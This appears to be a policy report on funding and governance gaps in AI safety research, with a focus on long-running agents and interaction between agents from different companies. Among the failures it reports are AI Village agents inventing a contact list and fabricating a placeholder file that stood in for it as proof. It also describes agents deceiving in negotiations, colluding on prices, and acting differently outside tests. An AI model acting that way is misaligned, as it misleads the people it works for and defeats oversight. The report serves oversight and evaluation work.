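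The four risks that every assessment under the Code must cover account for €6.8 million, or 75% of the total. None of the five lots is specifically about long deployment or interaction between companies' agents, though a contractor could study either as part of loss of control.

A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the weapons lot. It will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One of its members, SecureBio (2026), calls this its second major government contract for evaluating biological threats, after one from the American testing centre. These contracts give SecureBio a strong reason to keep specialising in biology.

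The Commission bought this work to enforce a rule, which is good evidence that rules can create a market for research. It is weaker evidence that the rule determined the subjects of the research. The American centre gave SecureBio a contract although it had no law like the AI Act to enforce, so a shared worry about biological weapons may explain both contracts and the rule.

Money from the companies themselves shows a similar pattern. The *AI Safety Fund* page of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the fund's donors, along with several philanthropies. The fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of agents, and synthetic content (text, images and other material made by AI). In December 2025, the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million.

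Biosecurity and cybersecurity are also the areas that company frameworks cover most fully. But three of these donors wrote the frameworks discussed earlier, so the overlap may only mean that they have the same priorities when funding research as when writing frameworks. None of those three frameworks has a separate threshold for synthetic content, which suggests that companies will fund some work that no release depends on.

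American research funding fits the argument less well. In June 2026, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a university research forum with expected grants of about $750,000 to $3 million. Griffin (2026) lists its themes as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attacks. The agencies are funding these fields even though no American law makes a release depend on results in any of them. Long deployment and interaction are not among the three themes, so these subjects can be left out even when funders are not seeking evidence for a release.

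### What researchers publish

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) suggests that requirements do not determine what researchers publish. If they did, there should be many papers on weapons tests and few on interacting agents. Only 6 of the 183 entries in the review's 12 categories of evaluation concern weapons of mass destruction. None of these categories is for interaction or for behaviour over months of use, but another part of the review lists 12 papers on tools for aligning several AI systems, including ways of testing them together, and 12 more on theory.

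These counts are rough. Arb Research, which produced the review, spent about two hours on each entry. It also ignored most work on misuse, which may explain the low count for weapons. People who test whether a model can help build a weapon also have good reason not to publish the details. The review's staff estimates fit the argument slightly better, with 10 to 50 people working on weapons evaluations and 10 to 15 on tools for multiple systems, but the ranges overlap.

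Naming a risk in a rule does not automatically produce tests for it. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) checked how well six common benchmarks cover the capabilities listed in the EU Code. It found 31 questions on cyberattacks, 17 on weapons, 5 on autonomy and none on evading human oversight. However, these benchmarks are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and developers use specialised tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper also appeared a month after the Code, too soon for the Code to have had much effect.

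*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on deployment. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. The researchers also used two AI models to sort the papers on testing, and the models classified only about 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with what happens after release.

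Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The search only identified subject matter, so a one-day study of medical advice would count as much as a one-year study. Universities don't release frontier models and need no evidence for a launch, yet the share of their papers on these subjects was only slightly higher than the companies' share. Something other than release requirements must be limiting university research on these subjects.

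Strauss and colleagues think one obstacle is access to data. Companies have logs of what their models do in use, while outsiders mostly rely on press reports of incidents or old collections of chats. Even Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting privacy, at the time of writing covered only people using Anthropic's own app and left out businesses that build on its models. Those businesses probably have many of the longest-running agents.

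Some of the neglect also seems to be older than the rules. *AI Safety for Everyone* appeared in February 2025, before the EU Code and the state laws but after the first company frameworks. The review sorts safety papers into eight types of risk. Changing conditions, which matter a great deal for long deployment, rank second from the bottom. Lack of monitoring ranks second from the top, so safety researchers had not entirely ignored the operation of AI systems.

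Counts of safety papers can also miss research that goes by another name. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences. The ethics papers dealt more with tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities. By the researchers' measure, 95.4% of the papers didn't engage meaningfully with the other field. A safety researcher could therefore think that nobody studies deployed systems when an ethics researcher has been doing so for years.

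None of these studies tracks research on a topic before and after a rule named it. The figures collected by Strauss and colleagues stop four months before the Code appeared. A better test would count evaluations of harmful manipulation, which the Code names, and of a comparable risk it leaves out, for two years before and after July 2025. If work on manipulation grew much faster than work on the other risk, the case that requirements steer research would be considerably stronger.

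### Other explanations for the gap

The methods may not be ready. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) reports that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor how large groups of agents change. It is hard to tell this explanation from a lack of demand, because methods tend to stay immature when nobody pays to develop them. If a few million dollars soon produced usable tests, the main obstacle would have been money. The problem would look more scientific if well-funded teams still had nothing usable after several years.

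Long studies are also awkward to publish. A researcher who watches a model for a year may finish after its developer has released two better ones, and reviewers may question whether findings about the old model still matter. Arb Research admits its review mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper on. A benchmark with 500 questions and a table of scores fits that description much better than a year of logs.

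Another explanation is that failures of single models are more urgent. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give this as part of the reason multi-agent risks have been neglected, since even one agent presents many unsolved problems. They add that systems of advanced agents were still rare, and that those in use, as in automated warehouses, were often tightly controlled. That was reasonable in February 2025, but it is less convincing now that agents from different companies encounter each other by accident on GitHub.

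Developers may also be studying long use already for commercial reasons, since a customer who wants an agent to work for a week will not keep paying for one that forgets its instructions partway through. OpenAI worked on this problem in its long-running model although no rule required it to. Companies may keep much of this work private. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

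Commercial incentives can also discourage this research. Logs that show a model manipulating users could help those users sue, so a company may prefer not to examine its logs too closely, or at least not to publish what it finds. A reporting duty would change these incentives more than a research grant would.

For long deployment, then, the missing requirement probably affects what companies share more than what they study. Interaction between companies' agents is different, because no developer gets the full benefit of making the whole population of agents safer. Hammond and colleagues compare many of these risks to collective action problems, in which each party waits for someone else to pay. The argument that missing requirements steer safety research is more convincing here, although there have been some clear counterexamples in the past two years.

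### Research that no rule required

The report by Hammond and colleagues is one of them. Its 44 authors include people at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It describes three ways groups of agents can fail. They can miscoordinate even though they want the same thing, come into conflict because they want different things, or collude when they should compete. The report also discusses seven factors that make these failures more likely, such as private information and feedback loops.

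In one of the report's new experiments, researchers trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then put both on a simulated road with an ambulance coming up behind them. The American rules called for moving right and the Indian rules for moving left. The two models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 trials (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without this training. Each model was following its own rules, so testing either one alone would have revealed nothing wrong. Both were versions of one company's model, but two companies could easily choose incompatible conventions too.

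Staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, organised the report. Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit that wants to reduce catastrophic risks from conflict and other causes. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page, it gave away about $30 million in 2025 and had earlier invested in Anthropic. The Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some contributors had other support, and one lists grants from the British government and OpenAI.

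Government interest played a part in starting the project, which followed discussions in 2023 with members of what is now Britain's AI Security Institute. But the institute was not asking developers for this kind of evidence, and no company needed the report to release a model.

The report then helped to attract more money. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Google.org and the British government agency ARIA offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of interacting agents. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* names the 2025 report as one of three papers that inspired the call. The call focuses on agents that different parties deploy, a subject close to what the rules leave out. The full amount would pay for 10 grants at the $1 million maximum, or about 33 at the smaller tier's $300,000 limit.

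The sum is similar to the value of the EU's whole tender, so a lack of requirements has not prevented all funding. The funders nevertheless accept part of the argument. They expect market forces to solve some of the problems and others to "fall through the gaps", and they ask applicants to explain why companies are unlikely to do the work for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind's part in the call is harder to reconcile with the claim that developers pay only for evidence a release depends on, because Google's own framework requires no tests with other developers' systems.

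Smaller examples include the Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, which invites work on the security of multi-agent systems, although the institute's $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year covers all its grants. Emergence AI had agent software to sell when it ran its simulated towns. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes a growing literature on safety among groups of agents, and some of the work it cites dates from 2023.

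This kind of funding is fragile because it depends on a few donors. If Macroscopic Ventures and Google changed their priorities, much of the field could lose its support within a year or two. A requirement would create steadier demand, since developers would have to keep buying tests as long as they kept releasing models.

### Choosing between neglected and usable research

Someone choosing a research agenda could treat a missing requirement as a reason either to produce the evidence or to work on something else. Evidence that nobody must produce may be neglected, in which case one more researcher can make a large difference. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers neglectedness when it awards grants by asking whether the work is "likely to be done anyway". But the evidence may also go unused, because no decision depends on it.

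A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the two considerations trade off. Suppose two projects, a better weapons test and a test of agents from several companies, would be equally valuable if someone used the results.

| Project | Chance that nobody else would do it | Chance that someone acts on it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons test | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Test of several companies' agents | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

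The weapons test scores slightly higher. But if the chance that someone acts on the interaction test rose from 5% to 7%, the interaction test would lead with 6.3% (90% of 7%). When a subject is this neglected, making a test slightly more useful matters more than making it even more original.

One way researchers can help bring about that improvement is to develop methods for decisions that somebody already has to make. The EU Code calls for tests that match the expected context of use, so a cheap, well-documented test for a purchasing agent would give the AI Office something specific to ask for. The Commission's template for monitoring high-risk systems is due by September 2027, and a method that is ready in 2026 has a much better chance of being included than one that arrives in 2028.

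Researchers have already demonstrated several times that agents can fail together or late in a task, and another example would probably not change many minds. Developers and regulators have more use for a failure rate, a short test that predicts the result of a long one, or a proposed limit with reasons for it. Such results could also persuade companies to track more dangers.

Someone also has to be able to understand the evidence. The EU AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They may find it easier to assess an attack that spreads from one agent to another than a theory of how agents form norms. Insurers might also use the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that insurance could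 encourage safer agents, but methods for pricing their failures are still at an early stage. An insurer would need to know how often agents fail over months of work, even if no law required developers to find out.

The best choice also depends on where a researcher works. Someone at a university can buy access to several companies' models and study how they interact without a developer's help, as the ambulance experiment and the simulated towns show on a small scale. Long deployment is much harder to study from outside, without real logs. Someone who works for a developer can more easily get those logs, and might do more good by measuring six months of agent behaviour than by adding to the company's weapons tests.

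It also helps to ask why a problem is still open. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems on which scientists lack a consensus from those where people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it. More research helps mainly with the first kind. If developers already know how to grade a monthly sample of conversations and choose not to, another paper on grading will change little. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area may have few listed problems because nobody understands it well enough to list them, so a short list is a poor reason to avoid the area.

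The case for researching the neglected subjects would be stronger if a regulator, a large customer or an insurer committed to using the results, or if a developer agreed to share records of long use. It would be weaker if the $10 million call produced good tests and no developer ran them. In that case, the problem would be that too few decisions depend on the evidence, and a researcher who cared about these risks might do better to help write the requirement.

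## Obstacles to requiring this evidence, and proposals to overcome them

Regulators could already require companies to measure how their own agents behave over months of use. A general duty to test interactions between different companies' systems would be premature, because no accepted test exists and no company can see all the systems involved. Companies also have reasons to keep their records private, and when several systems cause harm together, it may be unclear who is responsible. Each obstacle has at least a partial solution, but these solutions work much better where the companies share some rules.

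### Three tiers of shared control

The Australian nonprofit Gradient Institute built a framework around this point in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which it wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. The framework sorts uses of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, even if it buys the underlying models from somebody else. The agents have no conflicting owners, but they can still misinterpret each other, pass on errors or leak one user's data to another. They can also make the same mistake. The institute cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using one model to check another therefore catches fewer mistakes than it would if their errors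 were independent.

Under federated governance, agents from several organisations share an environment with common rules, which the organisations negotiate or a platform imposes. The agents may now have competing aims. They might bluff in a negotiation, use up a shared resource, or settle on high prices without exchanging messages. The institute compares this tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both countries follow an international framework. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty for AI, because agents have no equivalent international body and two rival sellers have less reason to cooperate than two control centres guiding the same plane.

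Open environments have no common rules. An agent may be unable to identify who runs the agent it is dealing with, or even whether it is dealing with an AI. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

| Tier | Failures that become important | Examples of controls | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Misunderstandings, spreading errors, false agreement, data leaks | Fixed message formats, tests of the whole system, returning to an earlier saved state | The organisation running the agents |
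| Federated | Deceptive bargaining, collusion, overuse of shared resources, unstable markets | Shared logs, joint tests, delays before deals become final, automatic pauses | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform or agreement for what passes between them |
| Open | Fake identities, compromised public tools, agents that copy themselves and keep running | Narrow permissions, distrust of unknown agents, verified identities | Each organisation for its own agents; only collective action for the rest |

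The risks accumulate, so an agent in an open environment can also fail in all the ways listed for the first two tiers. At every tier, the institute looks at how well an organisation can work out who caused an outcome, keep agents within their authority, supervise them, and evaluate the whole system. All four get harder as the shared rules weaken.

An agent's tier depends on where its owner deploys it, so a more capable model does not automatically belong in a higher tier. An agent can also change tiers by accident. If a company builds a customer-service agent for human customers and some customers start sending their own agents, the company has a multi-agent system that it never tested. A rule that applied only to products sold as multi-agent systems would miss this case.

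### One business trip in all three tiers

The institute's example for singular governance is a contractor who asks the company's assistant for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent, but the message leaves out the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

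A form with required fields would fix this, because the booking agent would see two blanks and ask for the missing information. The company can make that change on its own, and it can get good evidence of whether the change worked by sending 1,000 sample requests through both agents and counting the wrong tickets.

Now suppose an outside travel agency runs the booking agent. The Australian government's summary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a travel agent that serves a known organisation as an example of federated governance. A form is no longer enough, because the two companies may understand its fields differently. The agency might use "confirmed" to mean that it is holding a room until midnight, while the company's assistant treats the room as paid for.

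An assistant that checks its spending limit only at the start of a long negotiation could also agree to a price it no longer has authority to pay, if the company halves the limit partway through. The two companies could reduce these risks with a contract that defines the terms, requires both agents to restate the deal before committing, and allows a short period for cancellation. They could also test their agents together, which neither could do alone because each controls only one of the agents.

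In an open environment, the assistant might search the web for a cheaper room and find an unknown seller's agent with a hundred excellent reviews, all written by the seller under false identities. The company can cap the assistant's spending or restrict it to known sellers, but it cannot impose identity checks on the rest of the web.

The company's test results would also go out of date quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a reservation agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers are competing for the same scarce slots. A rule could reasonably require the company to show how its assistant handles dishonest sellers in a test and what the assistant has done in real use, but the company could not show that the whole marketplace is safe.

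### Measuring safety over time and in groups

The lack of an accepted measure is the most serious of the four obstacles. To test a group of agents, testers first have to decide which agents and connections belong to it, and these may change during use. Agents also adapt to each other, which changes their behaviour. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run. Gradient Institute's researchers conclude that current methods simplify so much that a wide gap remains between the test and real deployment.

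*Emergence World* proposes testing models in representative mixed populations. It argues that safety analysis should cover the whole deployed system, including the agents, their environment and the feedback between them. Its platform accepts models from any vendor and can stage shocks, such as an agent turning malicious, a phishing message or a sudden resource shortage. Testers can then see whether the damage spreads and how the group recovers. They can also switch off the live news and weather so that the next model faces the same conditions.

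A certification test could build on this by running the same population twice, once with the new model and once with an older model in its place. The tester would compare the harm to the whole group, because a new agent might follow every rule while provoking others to break them.

Such a certificate would be expensive and soon out of date. By the earlier calculation, catching a collapse that happens in one run out of 20 would take 59 runs. If each run used ten agents for 15 days, that would come to 8,850 days of agent activity (59 × 10 × 15). The runs could happen at the same time, but the tester would still have to pay for all of them. A mixture that was representative in January might not be by July, and if the tester published it, developers could train their models to do well in it. For now, mixed populations are more useful for discovering failures than as a pass-or-fail test.

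Repeated assessment during use avoids some of these problems because the real population is already there. Scientists, developers and officials from 13 countries, who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research, concluded that a single approval is not enough for agents. Agents collect memories and outside information as they work, so they may stop behaving as they did when they were approved. The participants want developers and deployers to keep monitoring agents in ways that do not rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

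They also compare field tests of AI to clinical drug trials, which begin with a few people under controlled conditions and then expand. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has proposed a similar approach for agents, in which people closely supervise a new system at first and the system automatically loses some independence if a security problem appears. OpenAI's limited internal release of its long-running model worked much the same way, although the company had not planned it as a trial.

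The comparison with drugs is limited because a tablet's chemical content stays the same, while an agent may have new tools, a large memory and different competitors by its sixth month on the market. Success with 100 customers is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will perform with 100,000 than it would be for most drugs.

Comparing an agent with its own earlier behaviour is simpler and would be good enough to require now. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests this comparison to keep tests from becoming outdated. Suppose long experience has established that an agent ignores a safety instruction in 1 session out of 1,000. A random sample of 10,000 sessions should contain about 10 such failures. If an assessor raises the alarm at 16 or more failures, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%, and the chance of detecting a doubled rate is about 84%. If the baseline is just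 one earlier sample with 10 failures, the threshold should be about 20, because chance could also have affected the earlier count.

This method detects change, which is much easier than establishing safety. An agent that was dangerous from the first day and stayed that way to the same degree would never set off the alarm. The method also depends on who or what grades the sessions. An AI grader with the same blind spots as the agent may miss the same failures every time. People would need to check a few hundred sessions by hand, including some that the grader had passed.

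### Testing what no company can see

A tester can usually buy access to several companies' models, but the systems in use are harder to obtain. A bank's agent, for example, combines a model with private instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and the bank has little reason to show these to a supplier whose agent will negotiate with its own.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes shared environments where several organisations test their agents together and all see the results. A shared agreement would make participation compulsory. Without one, an organisation can build stand-ins for the agents it expects to meet, possibly from copies of its own. This is cheaper, but the results depend on how closely the stand-ins match the real agents. For example, a company that tests its negotiating agent only against polite copies of that agent will learn little about how it handles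 an agent that lies.

Even a joint test cannot rule out hidden behaviour. One example is enough to show that an agent can deceive its partners, but an agent may still be capable of deception however many honest deals it makes. It might also behave well in the test and act differently once real money is involved.

Evidence from real use requires a different kind of cooperation. Each organisation could keep a log of what its own agents do and sign it cryptographically, so that others can detect later changes. If the organisations also used shared identifiers for the agents, an investigator could combine the logs from both sides. The combined logs would have exposed the bidding between the two purchasing agents in the earlier example. But a signature would prove only that an organisation vouches for its log, which could still be false.

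Shared environments and logs suit federated governance, where a contract or platform can require them. For example, a marketplace could exclude any agent that had not taken part in a joint test. No one controls which agents operate on the open web, and a legal duty on known companies would not cover the anonymous agents those companies deal with.

### Secrecy, near misses and outside reports

Companies may be reluctant to take part even when a test is technically possible. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that commercial sensitivities could complicate joint tests of agents from different companies. The Singapore participants point to secure testing facilities as a partial solution. In these facilities, the evaluator cannot copy the model, and the developer does not find out exactly which tests the evaluator runs. How much access each test needs is still an open question, and the facilities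 still need to be built.

Information about failures is harder to get than access to a model. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that are already known. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, no shared collection exists for the subtler failures that companies discover internally, although these would be the most useful for governing agents. Near-miss reporting would start to fill this gap by collecting cases where something went wrong but nobody was seriously harmed.

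One such case occurred in AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage. In mid-2025, four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event together. The o3 agent invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested it was the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed. They each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

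No reporting rule for serious incidents would cover this, even though a false belief passed between two developers' models and was then hard to correct. The same failure could cause harm if the file listed patients or debts. Outsiders know about it only because Sage runs the experiment in public. A company that saw its own agents do this at work could fix the problem without telling anyone.

The Singapore participants compare shared incident reporting to aviation, where competing aircraft makers pool their accident data. The comparison works fairly well for disasters but less well for near misses. A near collision between two planes is easy to recognise, but an agent that ignores an instruction and still finishes its task may look like a success, and the only evidence may be in a log that its owner can delete. A reporting rule would therefore need to list specific events, such as an agent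 using a password without permission or continuing after somebody told it to stop.

Third-party reports would reduce dependence on companies' honesty. Users and affected businesses sometimes notice a problem first. Researchers who studied posts on a ChatGPT forum found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before journalists reported on it. Like companies' own incident reports, such posts are poor evidence of how common a problem is. The person harmed may also be unable to tell which company's model was involved. A visible identifier for each agent would help with that. Regulators could use clusters of reports to decide which companies to ask for a proper sample.

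Competition law is a separate obstacle because it restricts what rivals may agree with each other and which commercial details they may share. Exchanging failure rates is probably less risky than discussing prices or release dates, but companies may be cautious about both. Joint action is even harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that operators have neither a forum nor legal cover for responding together when a failure spreads across several platforms. The institute's model for stopping such a failure is the circuit breaker that pauses a stock market. An exchange can do this because it runs the market, but no single operator runs all the services that connect agents.

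Secrecy and competition law are stronger objections to a voluntary reporting scheme than to a compulsory one. If the law sets the dates and contents of the reports, and each company sends its report to a regulator, the companies do not have to agree on anything among themselves. The regulator could then publish the totals without revealing which company supplied which figures.

### Responsibility for joint harm

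*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives three reasons why it can be hard to say which agent was responsible when several agents cause harm. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but too complicated for investigators to find the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step, because many reasonable actions added up to a bad result. Better logs help with the first two problems but not the third.

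The institute proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An organisation can name an owner for each agent or process, who is accountable for it whether or not a failure can be traced to a single cause. Organisations that share a platform can also agree on how to divide liability, settle disputes and respond together to a data leak. In the business trip example, the contract could make the travel agency pay for any booking its agent made unless the price had been restated and accepted.

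This does not help people who never signed the contract. If two companies' pricing agents push up hotel room prices, the companies benefit at travellers' expense. Each company could name a responsible owner for its agent and still have no reason to investigate.

In open environments, investigators may not be able to find an agent's owner. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. The institute's closest comparison is Let's Encrypt, a service that made secure websites nearly universal by giving out free certificates. A similar service for agents would be valuable because it would help investigators find an agent's owner after something went wrong. But a certificate wouldn't show that the agent was safe to deal with, just as a website's certificate helps visitors confirm which site they have reached but doesn't show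 whether the site is honest.

The institute makes no policy recommendations and leaves it to lawyers to decide who should be liable. Even before that is settled, a rule can require every company to keep and analyse records of its own agents, much as a driver can be required to report a collision before anyone decides who caused it.

### The case for waiting

A good reason to delay any requirement is that an early test could become a formality. Companies would learn to pass it, officials would collect the results, and both might stop looking for better evidence. The Singapore participants note that developers' new benchmarks are regularly gamed and outgrown, which makes this worry realistic. Frequent tests can also crowd out careful ones, as Anthropic found when it had to run its full evaluations every three months.

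The worry applies mainly to rules that name a particular test. A company can prepare for a test in a simulated town much more easily than for a review of a random sample of what its customers did last month. A rule based on such samples would still need revising, and legislators could make it expire after three years unless somebody shows that the results have been useful.

Another obstacle is that there may be few interacting systems to test. In mid-2026, the institute's interviews with Australian and other industry representatives suggested that companies rarely chose to connect agents from different parts of their business. Customer-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks and strict limits. A broad duty to test interaction would have made many companies prepare for situations they did not yet face.

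But agents also interact without anyone planning it, through shared documents, public websites and customers' own software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that identity systems, monitoring and ways to stop a spreading failure are cheaper to build while these environments are still forming, and may be impossible to add later. This is a strong argument for requiring identifiers and logs early, but a weaker one for a full programme of joint tests.

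The cost of an assessment would weigh more heavily on small companies. An assessment that cost $2 million a year would take 0.4% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 40% from one that earns $5 million. If the rule covered both, the smaller company might leave the market or never enter it, and the largest developers would face less competition. A revenue threshold like the ones in California and New York would prevent this. But it would also leave out small companies that together run many agents, so it suits tests of a single product better than measuring a whole market.

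Perhaps the best objection to placing a duty on model providers is that deployers are better placed to carry it out. A deployer decides what an agent may do, which tools it gets and how long it can run unattended, and often holds the best records. Under singular governance, nearly all the controls in the institute's framework belong to the organisation that deploys the agents, and it can switch them off without asking anybody.

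A single deployer has too little data to recognize a pattern of rare failures. Suppose 1,000 deployers each run 3,000 sessions a year with the same model, which fails dangerously in 1 session out of 10,000. Each deployer would average 0.3 failures a year, and 74% of them would see none. Those that did see one could easily dismiss it as a fluke. Together they would have about 300 failures in 3 million sessions, a clear pattern that only someone with the combined records could find. The provider is also the only one who can retrain the model. It therefore makes sense for deployers to keep records and control permissions while the provider looks for patterns across deployers.

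### A narrow requirement

The narrowest rule worth having would first cover agents that a model provider runs itself, because the provider already has the records. It would make continued long-running use depend on evidence from deployment. For interaction between different companies' systems, it would require only information, since nobody yet knows what a passing score should be. The numbers in this draft are illustrative.

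| Question | Draft answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | Six months of public use, then every six further months until withdrawal. The next assessment comes early if customers' longest tasks become twice as long as those in the last one. |
| What unit does it cover? | An agent product that the provider of a model with systemic risk runs itself, with its normal tools and memory, and that can work unattended for more than an hour. |
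| What evidence must the provider produce? | Failure rates from 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and another 10,000 from the longest tenth of tasks, graded as they were before release. Also the results of one test with agents built on at least two other developers' models. |
| Who checks it? | An independent evaluator chooses the sessions and the other agents, checks some of the grading by hand, and sends the results to the regulator. |
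| What happens if it is missing or bad? | If the failure rates are missing, the provider limits unattended tasks to the longest it has properly assessed. If they have clearly risen, it has 30 days to show that the risk is still acceptable or apply a stricter limit. A missing interaction test leads to a fine, but a bad result only has to be reported. |

Before release, the provider would have to list the failures it will count, so that it could not drop an embarrassing one later. The list might include taking an action without permission, ignoring a safety instruction and deceiving a user. The separate sample of long tasks matters because short sessions will usually far outnumber long ones. Without it, an agent that behaved badly only after two days of work could still have an excellent average. A provider whose product had fewer than 10,000 long tasks would submit all of them. The evaluator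 would also need to protect customers' privacy when analysing the sessions.

In the earlier example, a provider tested its model on two-hour tasks, released it in March and never changed it. If customers were giving it day-long tasks by June, the assessment would come early and would have to include those tasks. The provider could not avoid this by arguing that the software was the same. If it failed to produce the evidence, customers could keep using the model only for tasks of up to two hours. This penalty is much milder than withdrawal, so a regulator might be willing to impose it.

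The interaction test could be small. For a travel assistant, the evaluator might run 500 negotiations with sellers' agents built on two other companies' models, with some of the sellers made dishonest. It would then run the same negotiations with sellers built on the assistant's own model. A large difference in results would show that tests within one company's family of models had missed something. After two or three rounds of testing, the regulator would have some basis for setting a limit or for deciding that the test was not worth its cost.

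The EU's AI Office could attach this assessment to the six-monthly updates that the Code of Practice already calls for, if a revised Code removed the exceptions for unchanged and older models. California could include it in the testing during deployment that state officials recommended in November.

The draft does not cover a bank that runs its own agent on another company's model, although a later version could require the bank to keep logs in a common format and share failure counts with the model's provider. It would not detect two purchasing agents bidding up a price unless the evaluator happened to choose that task. It would do little about anonymous agents on the open web, whose owners would probably have to be made identifiable first.
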